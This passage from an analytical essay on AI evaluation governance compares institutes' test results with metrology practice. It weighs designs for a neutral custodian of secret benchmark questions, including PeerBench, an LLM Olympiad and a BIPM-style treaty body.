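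The limit can't explain the 23-point gap, because no run hit it on the Singaporean scenarios. The institutes also differed in how they simulated the person instructing the agent. In Singapore, the agent and an AI-simulated user took turns speaking. In Korea, the agent had to call the user as it would any other tool, so an agent that didn't call would have missed information. Korea also used live services for some tools, while Singapore used imitations.

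Grading may also have contributed. Staff checked a sample of the AI grader's decisions for Model B on these scenarios and agreed with all 61 in Singapore and 59 of 61 in Korea. Two disagreements are too few to give a reliable error rate. But each run was graded on about ten criteria, so if the grader erred on one criterion in 30, more than a quarter of the runs would contain at least one wrong grade. To find the cause, the institutes would have to exchange one component at a time, for instance by having Korea repeat Model B's runs with Singapore's simulated user.

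### One joint result from Britain and America

In July 2026 UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings a week after the model's release. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

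The two institutes published a single set of results, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same scores separately. Publishing jointly is reasonable for an urgent assessment. But the institutes could compare their methods on an older model and include any difference in the uncertainty they state for the next urgent assessment.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose four institutes, North, East, South and West, test one frozen model on the same 500 tasks. Each reports a standard uncertainty that covers the randomness of the model's answers and any doubts about the institute's own set-up. This excludes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because that choice is the same for all four.

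| Institute | Score | Standard uncertainty | Difference from the weighted mean | Expanded uncertainty of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 62% | 1.5 | +1.1 | 2.3 |
| East | 63% | 2.0 | +2.1 | 3.5 |
| South | 61% | 2.0 | +0.1 | 3.5 |
| West | 52% | 3.0 | −8.9 | 5.7 |

The mean, weighted as in the kilogram comparisons, is 60.9 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 0.97 points. Each institute's score is part of the mean, which slightly reduces the uncertainty of the difference between the score and the mean. For West, the expanded uncertainty of that difference (two standard uncertainties) is 2√(3² − 0.97²), or 5.7 points. West's score is 8.9 points below the mean, which is more than the expanded uncertainty, so West has probably overlooked something.

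West's staff compare their logs with the others' and find that 14 per cent of West's runs hit a time limit. West counted these as failures, while the other three left such runs out. Leaving them out gives West a score of 52/0.86, or about 60 per cent, which agrees with the others' scores.

The comparison has revealed the cause, but it has not shown that West was wrong, because a company that wants to know how often the model will finish a job might prefer West's rule. PTB, by contrast, was clearly mistaken when it underestimated the oxygen on its silicon spheres, because the spheres had a definite mass that its result was supposed to match.

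A weighted mean may also be the wrong summary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to grade answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model when measuring its best performance. Poor prompts generally make that measurement too low. If West had scored 52 because of poor prompts, including its result in the mean would understate the model's ability. The highest score that other institutes could reproduce would be a better estimate.

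### Does agreement show more than a shared method?

Mass has a definition that doesn't depend on any one laboratory's method, so all the laboratories could agree and still be wrong. Capability has no such definition, so if four institutes agree that a model scores 61 per cent, they may have shown only that they test it in the same way. In the Singapore–Korea test, for example, one model graded the runs and simulated the user for both institutes. Any blind spot it had would have affected both sets of scores, and the institutes could discover it only by having people check the grades.

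In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) accepts much of this objection, arguing that what counts as capability depends on the operations and scales that evaluators choose. Two one-kilogram weights together balance a two-kilogram weight, but two models that each score 30 per cent don't combine into one that scores 60. Evaluators also have to infer capability from indirect signs, as psychologists do with intelligence, and a model that does well in one setting may do badly in another.

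Perrier works out the conditions under which a number can represent capability. One theory Perrier draws on treats measurement as matching relations between numbers to relations between the things measured, so model *x* should get a number at least as high as model *y*'s exactly when *x* is at least as capable as *y*. This works only if the models can be put in a consistent order.

Suppose three models rank A, B, C in mathematics, B, C, A in programming and C, A, B in law, and "more capable" means better in most subjects. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No single score for each model can represent this, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. The evaluators would have to score each subject separately or decide how much each one counts.

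Changing the set-up can also change which model ranks higher. On the Korean scenarios, Model B met 93.5 per cent of the criteria for completing tasks in Singapore's runs, compared with 86.4 per cent for Model A. In Korea's runs, Model A led by 90.2 per cent to 84.5. Which model was better at these tasks therefore depended on the software used.

Others borrow from educational testing, which has long measured abilities that nobody can observe directly. CAISI combines the results of many hacking tasks into one scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should have odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance.

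That is something like a unit, but a model's position still depends on the tasks used to measure it. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the scale using ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions also reflect other kinds of hacking. If Kimi K3 is unusually bad at ExploitBench's kind of task, its position understates its general skill. CAISI gives it a wider margin of error, but that mainly reflects the smaller number of tasks.

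Hardness is a better model than mass. In the Rockwell test, a machine presses a diamond cone or a metal ball into a sample with a fixed force, and a formula turns the depth of the dent into a hardness number. A different cone or force gives a different scale, and there is no true Rockwell hardness apart from the procedure. National metrology institutes still compare their hardness machines, and engineers rely on the numbers because they help predict how a metal will wear. The objection is right that agreement shows a shared method, but a shared method is worth having if its results predict something people care about.

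### What the institutes would have to define

The Network's guidance asks evaluators to give a precise definition of what they are measuring, to say what it excludes, and to measure its components separately. It covers automatically graded tests and leaves most of the special problems of agents to other documents, although the third exercise and the Singapore–Korea test both dealt with agents. Before institutes could compare procedures for testing agents, they would have to agree on at least four things:

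- **The object.** They could test a model alone or the whole product, with its tools and safety filters. In February 2026 UK AISI still described the testing of whole systems as an open question.
- **Typical or best performance.** On InterCode, Model F solved 57 per cent of the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and for Model E the figure was 49 per cent. Counting a puzzle as solved after one success in ten would therefore give a much higher score than averaging the attempts.
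- **Unfinished and untestable cases.** An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Singapore and Korea left such cases out of their safety scores. For Model C on the Korean scenarios, they made up 2.5 per cent of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1 per cent in Korea's, so the two safety scores covered different amounts of risky behaviour.
- **The grader.** The definition would have to name the criteria and the grading model, and say how many of its decisions people must check.

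A definition like this would let institutes identify who had departed from the procedure. They would need other evidence to show that the score predicts anything outside the test. CAISI points out that the network in the Kimi K3 test had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. Two institutes could both find that a model reaches step 17 and still not know how it would do against a company that actively defends its network. They would also have to test models on defended networks and check whether the models that get furthest in the simulation do best on those networks too.

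## Would a permanent secretariat make a better custodian?

National institutes can compare their testing procedures on public questions, but someone still has to keep the secret questions, write replacements and run new models on them. Some researchers want a neutral body to do this. Metrology has had one for 150 years, the BIPM, whose treaty makes it hard for any one member state to control it. A permanent staff like the BIPM's would help an AI custodian most with keeping questions and testing models, and less with comparing institutes and publishing results.

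### How the treaty divides control

The Bureau's director has a vote on the International Committee (CIPM), alongside 18 elected members, each from a different country. One country can hold at most two of the 19 votes, and only if the director is one of its citizens. The Regulations in BIPM's *Convention du Mètre et Règlement Annexe* require the Committee's president, its secretary and the director to come from three different countries, so citizens of one country cannot both lead the Committee and run the laboratories it supervises.

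The General Conference of member governments elects the Committee by secret ballot, and the Committee chooses its president, its secretary and the director in the same way. Because the ballots are secret, a government that bribes or threatens a voter can't check how that voter voted.

Under the CIPM's rules of procedure (2021), members do not represent their governments or institutes while serving on the Committee. They must disclose possible conflicts of interest and step aside if required. This safeguard is weaker than a secret ballot because it relies on members to disclose their own conflicts. The Committee meets in private but publishes its decisions and minutes.

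Each state has one vote at the Conference, however much it pays. Under the 1921 rules, contributions depended on population, but each state paid between 0.5 and 15 per cent of the total. Later Conferences adopted a scale modelled on the United Nations' and kept a minimum and a maximum. With a ceiling of 15 per cent, at least seven states have to share the cost, and the Bureau would keep most of its income if any one of them left.

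The Regulations also let a single state block an increase in the Bureau's funding. This protects members from unexpected bills, but an AI custodian's costs could rise quickly, and under the same rule one government could stop it from keeping up with new models.

If a state pays nothing for three years, it loses the benefits of membership, and the other members cover its share as a loan. After three more years, the treaty excludes the state. CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026) records that Iran was paying off old contributions to avoid suspension on 1 January 2027.

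Governments also receive an annual report on the Bureau's administration and finances, including the next year's expected spending and each state's share, so they can notice trouble before the next Conference, which may be years away.

A member state may leave on a year's notice, but it gives up its share of the ownership of the prototypes and the Bureau. It can't demand a cylinder or force a sale. This rule would do little to protect a set of questions, because a government that had received them could leave and keep a copy. The members of an AI custodian could own the questions jointly, but they shouldn't receive them.

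At the end of 2025 the BIPM had 64 member states and 36 associates, which pay a subscription and have fewer rights. It budgeted €14.7 million for the year, received €15.3 million and finished with a surplus of about €0.9 million. Its budget pays for work on time, electricity, chemistry and radiation as well as mass.

### Which jobs need a permanent staff?

The Bureau keeps standards, calibrates other institutes' standards, runs comparisons and publishes the results. Nobody has used the international prototype since 2014, so keeping it now takes little work. Keeping a secret test set takes much more, because the custodian has to go on writing questions. By Xiao and Cheng's standard, a custodian needs about 2,650 items in each set to detect a five-point leak reliably. If each item cost €1,000 to write and review (an invented figure), replacing one set every year would cost €2.65 million, or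 18 per cent of the Bureau's 2025 budget. A research group could pay for this out of a grant, but the work would have to continue after the grant ended.

A permanent staff may also be better at computer security. Annette Koo, who became the Bureau's director in January 2026, told the Committee that the Bureau regularly tests its staff with fake phishing messages, and that most of those who fail are new arrivals. Anyone who fails has to take a training course, and Koo had anecdotal evidence that they don't fail twice. An organisation that recruited new helpers for every round of testing would have many more beginners with access to its files.

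Calibration is the Bureau's closest equivalent to testing a model on the secret set. In 2025 the Bureau calibrated five platinum-iridium prototypes and 18 stainless-steel standards for 13 national institutes, according to BIPM's *Annual Review 2025*. It serves institutes that have no experiment of their own for realizing the kilogram, and an AI custodian could likewise serve countries that can't afford their own AI institute. The Bureau can work in two batches a year because mass standards change slowly. AI developers release models throughout the year, and a score that arrives six months late may describe a model that few people still use. A custodian would need engineers available all the time to test models on release, but it could borrow them from its members if it tested on fixed dates.

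Comparisons can do without a permanent body more easily. The Bureau ran the 2024 kilogram comparison, but its members also organise comparisons among themselves, and Singapore and Korea tested the same AI agents without a secretariat. The main difficulty for temporary organisers is linking one comparison to the next, because someone has to store the frozen reference models, the software and the logs. One institute could store them for all the others.

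Publishing results costs little, and whether a custodian can do it depends more on its rights than on its staff. The BIPM's database holds 2,010 comparisons and more than 26,000 peer-reviewed statements of what institutes can measure. An AI custodian could put its scores on an ordinary website if it had the right to publish every result. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission even to reveal who had paid for its FrontierMath problems, and a permanent staff with the same contract would have needed it too.

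The Bureau is poorly equipped to do this work. None of the nine main activities in its programme for 2024 to 2027 is AI testing. Its digital team is small, relies heavily on help from national institutes, and was recruiting a software developer in March 2026. If AI evaluators want a similar secretariat, they will probably have to build one or expand an institute that already tests models.

### Proposals for a neutral host

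Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, call for AI tests to work more like supervised examinations. They suggest NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit foundation as the host, funded by submission fees and public money. An exam board would have rotating members from several institutions. They don't explain who would choose the members, or what would happen if a major developer refused to take part.

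*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) divides the work among four groups so that nobody controls the whole process. A steering committee sets the rules, a task committee selects and seals the problems, operators run the models, and a separate team writes the report. This resembles the treaty's separation of president, secretary and director. But Cruz and Aji have in mind an event attached to a research workshop, and leave most questions of governance and money to its organisers.

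Bucknall and colleagues' neutral intermediary is a third version of the idea. None of these proposals has rules on voting, contributions and withdrawal as detailed as the Metre Convention's, but they are more specific about how the tests would run.

### PeerBench's network of test writers

Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench, in which many people contribute tests. A contributor writes a set of questions and a program to score the answers, then registers a hash of both, which makes any later change detectable. The contributor runs the test on every registered model. At least three randomly assigned reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. The test stays in a pool of fixed size until PeerBench retires it to make room for a new one. PeerBench then publishes the questions, the models' answers and the reviews, and never uses the test again.

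A model's score is an average over the tests, with better tests counting for more. Wohnig and colleagues suggest this weight for each test:

*w* = max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 × min(2, *ρ*/100)),

where *q* is the reviewers' average rating and *ρ* is the contributor's reputation. They say the formula is open to change, and it should change. A test rated 0 gets a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, while a test rated 0.8 gets only 0.56 if its contributor has none. A well-known contributor's mediocre test can therefore count for more than a newcomer's better one.

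The system for judging reviewers has a more serious flaw. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see one another's ratings of the same test, so they can protect their reputations by copying. A reviewer who reports an error that everyone else missed will lose reputation, at least until the others change their minds. Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests that such errors are common in difficult tests. PeerBench could hide the ratings until every reviewer had finished, and reward reviewers for finding errors that others confirmed after publication.

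A hash also can't prove that a test stayed secret. A contributor could register a test honestly and then send it to a friend at an AI company. Wohnig and colleagues hope to catch this by comparing a model's scores across contributors, and they would confiscate cheaters' deposits. If a model scored 95 on one person's tests and 60 on everyone else's, the cheating would be obvious. An advantage of three or four points would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

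The prototype also tests models on servers that their developers control. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's later model might have trained on questions sent to its earlier one. They expect the later model's score to become fair once PeerBench has retired those questions, but by then the model may be out of date. They also describe testing all registered models at the same time on the same unused questions, which would be fairer but would use up questions faster and make developers wait.

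PeerBench still relies on a central server to schedule reviews, store the tests and publish the rankings. Whoever runs that server would have many of a custodian's powers.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Beforehand, the organisers would publish the rules, time limits, scoring policy and a hash of the encrypted problems, but keep even the types of task secret. Developers would submit a fixed version of each model before seeing any problems. The organisers would then run every model with the same software and publish the problems and code within a few weeks of the results.

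The event would take 13 to 18 weeks from the call for problems to the end of testing. A developer couldn't try 27 versions and publish the best score, although it could still choose its entry by testing many versions privately on other problems. Because everyone could soon read the questions, people would find errors much sooner than in a set that stays secret for years. If the organisers found a scoring error during the event, they would have to disclose it, correct it and rerun every model.

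The proposed pilot would have only five to ten tasks, with 100 to 500 questions in each. Adding questions would not make up for having so few tasks. If a model's true scores on different kinds of task vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over eight randomly chosen tasks would have a standard error of about five points (15/√8), even if each task had a million questions. Cruz and Aji recognise this problem and recommend publishing each task's score instead of relying on the overall ranking.

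The organisers would accept commercial models through their developers' servers, but report those results separately as less trustworthy, because they couldn't tell whether a server had secretly passed a question to another model. Their strongest guarantees would therefore apply only to models whose developers hand over the weights, which excludes most of the leading models unless the organisers adopt double-blind testing.

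No one has yet run a pilot. If the event became annual, its organisers would also need a way to compare results across years. Cruz and Aji suggest keeping a small bank of unused questions from one year to the next. Someone would have to guard that bank between events, so even this design would need a custodian.

### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues focus less on who holds a test than on which parts of it should be secret. They would hide its content (the questions, the answer key and the rules for turning answers into a total score) and publish its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). Their example is the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

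Their case for hiding the scoring rules comes partly from economics. In one model they cite, an employer who announces that it will choose at random between two bonus formulas can get an employee to spread effort across several tasks, because the employee can't safely neglect any of them. Similarly, a developer that didn't know how much mathematics counted would have less reason to train for it at the expense of everything else.

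Secret scoring rules also give the custodian too much freedom. Suppose model A scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in law, while model B scores 66 and 74. If mathematics counts for 60 per cent of the total, A wins 72 to 69.2. If it counts for 40 per cent, B wins 70.8 to 68. A custodian that chose the formula after seeing the results could therefore choose the winner. It could avoid suspicion of doing so by registering a hash of the formula before the test and revealing the formula afterwards.

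Any custodian, including a national institute, could adopt this division. Truong and colleagues rate NIST's face recognition programme high on trust because NIST is a government body with no commercial stake in the results. They find its design only moderately public, since outsiders can read the protocols but learn little about the specific tasks.

The table compares these designs with a treaty body, which is hypothetical:

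| Design | Who keeps the questions | When outsiders can read them | Comparing models tested years apart | Main opening for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerBench | Contributors and a central server | When PeerBench retires the test | Difficult, because the pool changes | Contributors or server logs |
| LLM Olympiad | A small task committee | Within weeks of the results | Difficult, because the tasks change | Hidden changes behind a commercial model's server |
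| Private questions, public design | Any custodian | Possibly never, but the design is public | Possible while the questions stay secret and hard enough | Depends on the custodian |
| National programme | One government institute | Often never | Possible, using the same data | Pressure on one government |
| Treaty body | A permanent international staff | After retirement, if its rules require it | Possible, using stored reference models | Pressure on several governments |

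National programmes have the advantage of already having laboratories, budgets and legal powers, but other countries may not trust them. A Chinese developer might doubt that NIST would treat it fairly, and an American developer might have the same doubt about a Chinese institute. Cai describes a similar problem, countries' dependence on French standards, which the Metre Convention solved by making the new prototypes joint property.

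### Could a treaty body keep up with AI?

The General Conference meets only every four to six years, according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026). The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from launch to saturation in 14 months, so three such tests could be launched and saturated, one after another, between two Conferences.

But a Conference doesn't have to approve individual tests. In metrology it decides larger matters, such as its October 2026 vote to stop adding leap seconds to the world's official time from May 2027. The Committee and its advisers handle more routine work. The Committee can vote by correspondence once every member has had a chance to give an opinion, and it had made two decisions this way by its March 2026 session. The committee on mass has changed the agreed value of the kilogram twice since 2021 under rules fixed in advance. An AI custodian's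 staff could replace questions under similar rules without asking any government.

The budget is harder to adjust quickly. In March 2026 the Committee was already discussing the Bureau's work for 2028 to 2031. An AI custodian on that schedule would have to guess five years ahead what testing models would cost, and if it guessed too low, it could be unable to afford to test the most capable ones. It would need a reserve fund or the power to raise its fees between Conferences.

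Setting up a treaty body could also take years, although the Metre Convention took effect on 1 January 1876, a little over seven months after 17 states signed it. But its members wanted much the same thing, which may not be true of today's AI powers. A few national institutes could start with a written agreement and a shared staff, then negotiate a treaty once they knew which rules worked.

### One vault is one target

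A central custodian would attract thieves, including governments with skilled hackers. It would still be much safer than having ten institutes hold copies of the same questions, because any one of the institutes could leak the whole set.

The comparison is less favourable to a single custodian if the ten institutes each hold a different set. If every holder is equally likely to have a leak, the institutes would on average lose the same share of the questions each year as the custodian. But a leak at the custodian would expose every question at once, and its larger collection would probably attract more skilled thieves. Copying a file might also go unnoticed, unlike stealing a platinum cylinder.

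The custodian can limit the damage by encrypting each set separately and keeping the reserve offline. It could divide the key to the reserve among officials from different countries, as with the vault at Sèvres. A thief who broke into the office would then get only the questions in current use. An employee who reads the questions while preparing a test could still leak them, so the custodian should also limit how many each person sees.

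### Developers gain from a wrong score

The Metre Convention's safeguards work partly because its members want their measurements to agree. If Germany's kilogram is wrong, German laboratories and manufacturers suffer, so PTB has good reason to find and correct its mistakes. A developer whose model scores ten points too high has little reason to report the error. Its government may also prefer to leave the error alone if it wants the country's AI industry to succeed.

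Secret ballots and limits on nationality would make it harder for one government to control the custodian, but several governments could still want the same weak test, and developers could lobby all of them. The custodian should therefore run the tests itself, give developers no vote, and publish every score. It also shouldn't depend on developers' fees. If no developer could pay more than 15 per cent of the budget, it would take at least seven to fund it fully. Only a few companies build the leading models, so governments or foundations would have to cover much of the cost.

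The Bureau has some experience of commercial pressure. In March 2026 Koo told the Committee that the Bureau was taking less part in an international network of standards and measurement bodies because the network had come to include private interests. A Spanish member of the Committee agreed that private institutions in the network were pushing their own agendas. The Bureau could reduce its role because it had other places to do the same work, but an AI custodian has to keep working with developers because they hold the models it needs to test.

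Experts can also have too much influence over their own institution. Koo noted that other organisations' representatives on the committee for measurement guides often come from national metrology institutes, so metrologists "may be 'talking to ourselves'". An AI custodian run entirely by evaluation researchers could have the same problem. It should give some seats to organisations that use the scores, such as hospitals or regulators, which would notice if a high score didn't lead to good results in practice.

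### Who checks a secret test?

A permanent custodian could hide its mistakes for longer than the organisers of a single event. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders find errors, and the custodian could then correct old scores. Wohnig and colleagues also want each test released with a summary of its topics and difficulty. For questions still in use, the custodian could rely on random audits like those Rajore and colleagues propose.

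This doesn't work as well for tests of dangerous abilities. A question about making a biological weapon, or a good answer to it, may still be dangerous after the question is retired. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of sensitive tasks or removing parts of them, but for some tests the custodian would have to rely permanently on auditors with security clearance.

Many governments wouldn't give their weapons and hacking questions to an international staff. Canada's institute argues for openness but already makes an exception for such questions. A treaty that required members to share them might keep the most capable institutes from joining. The custodian could begin with tests of ordinary abilities, such as mathematics, programming and office work, while each government kept its own weapons and hacking questions. Institutes could still check one another's methods by running harmless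 tasks with the same software. But the custodian would then have no independent evidence about the abilities that worry governments most.
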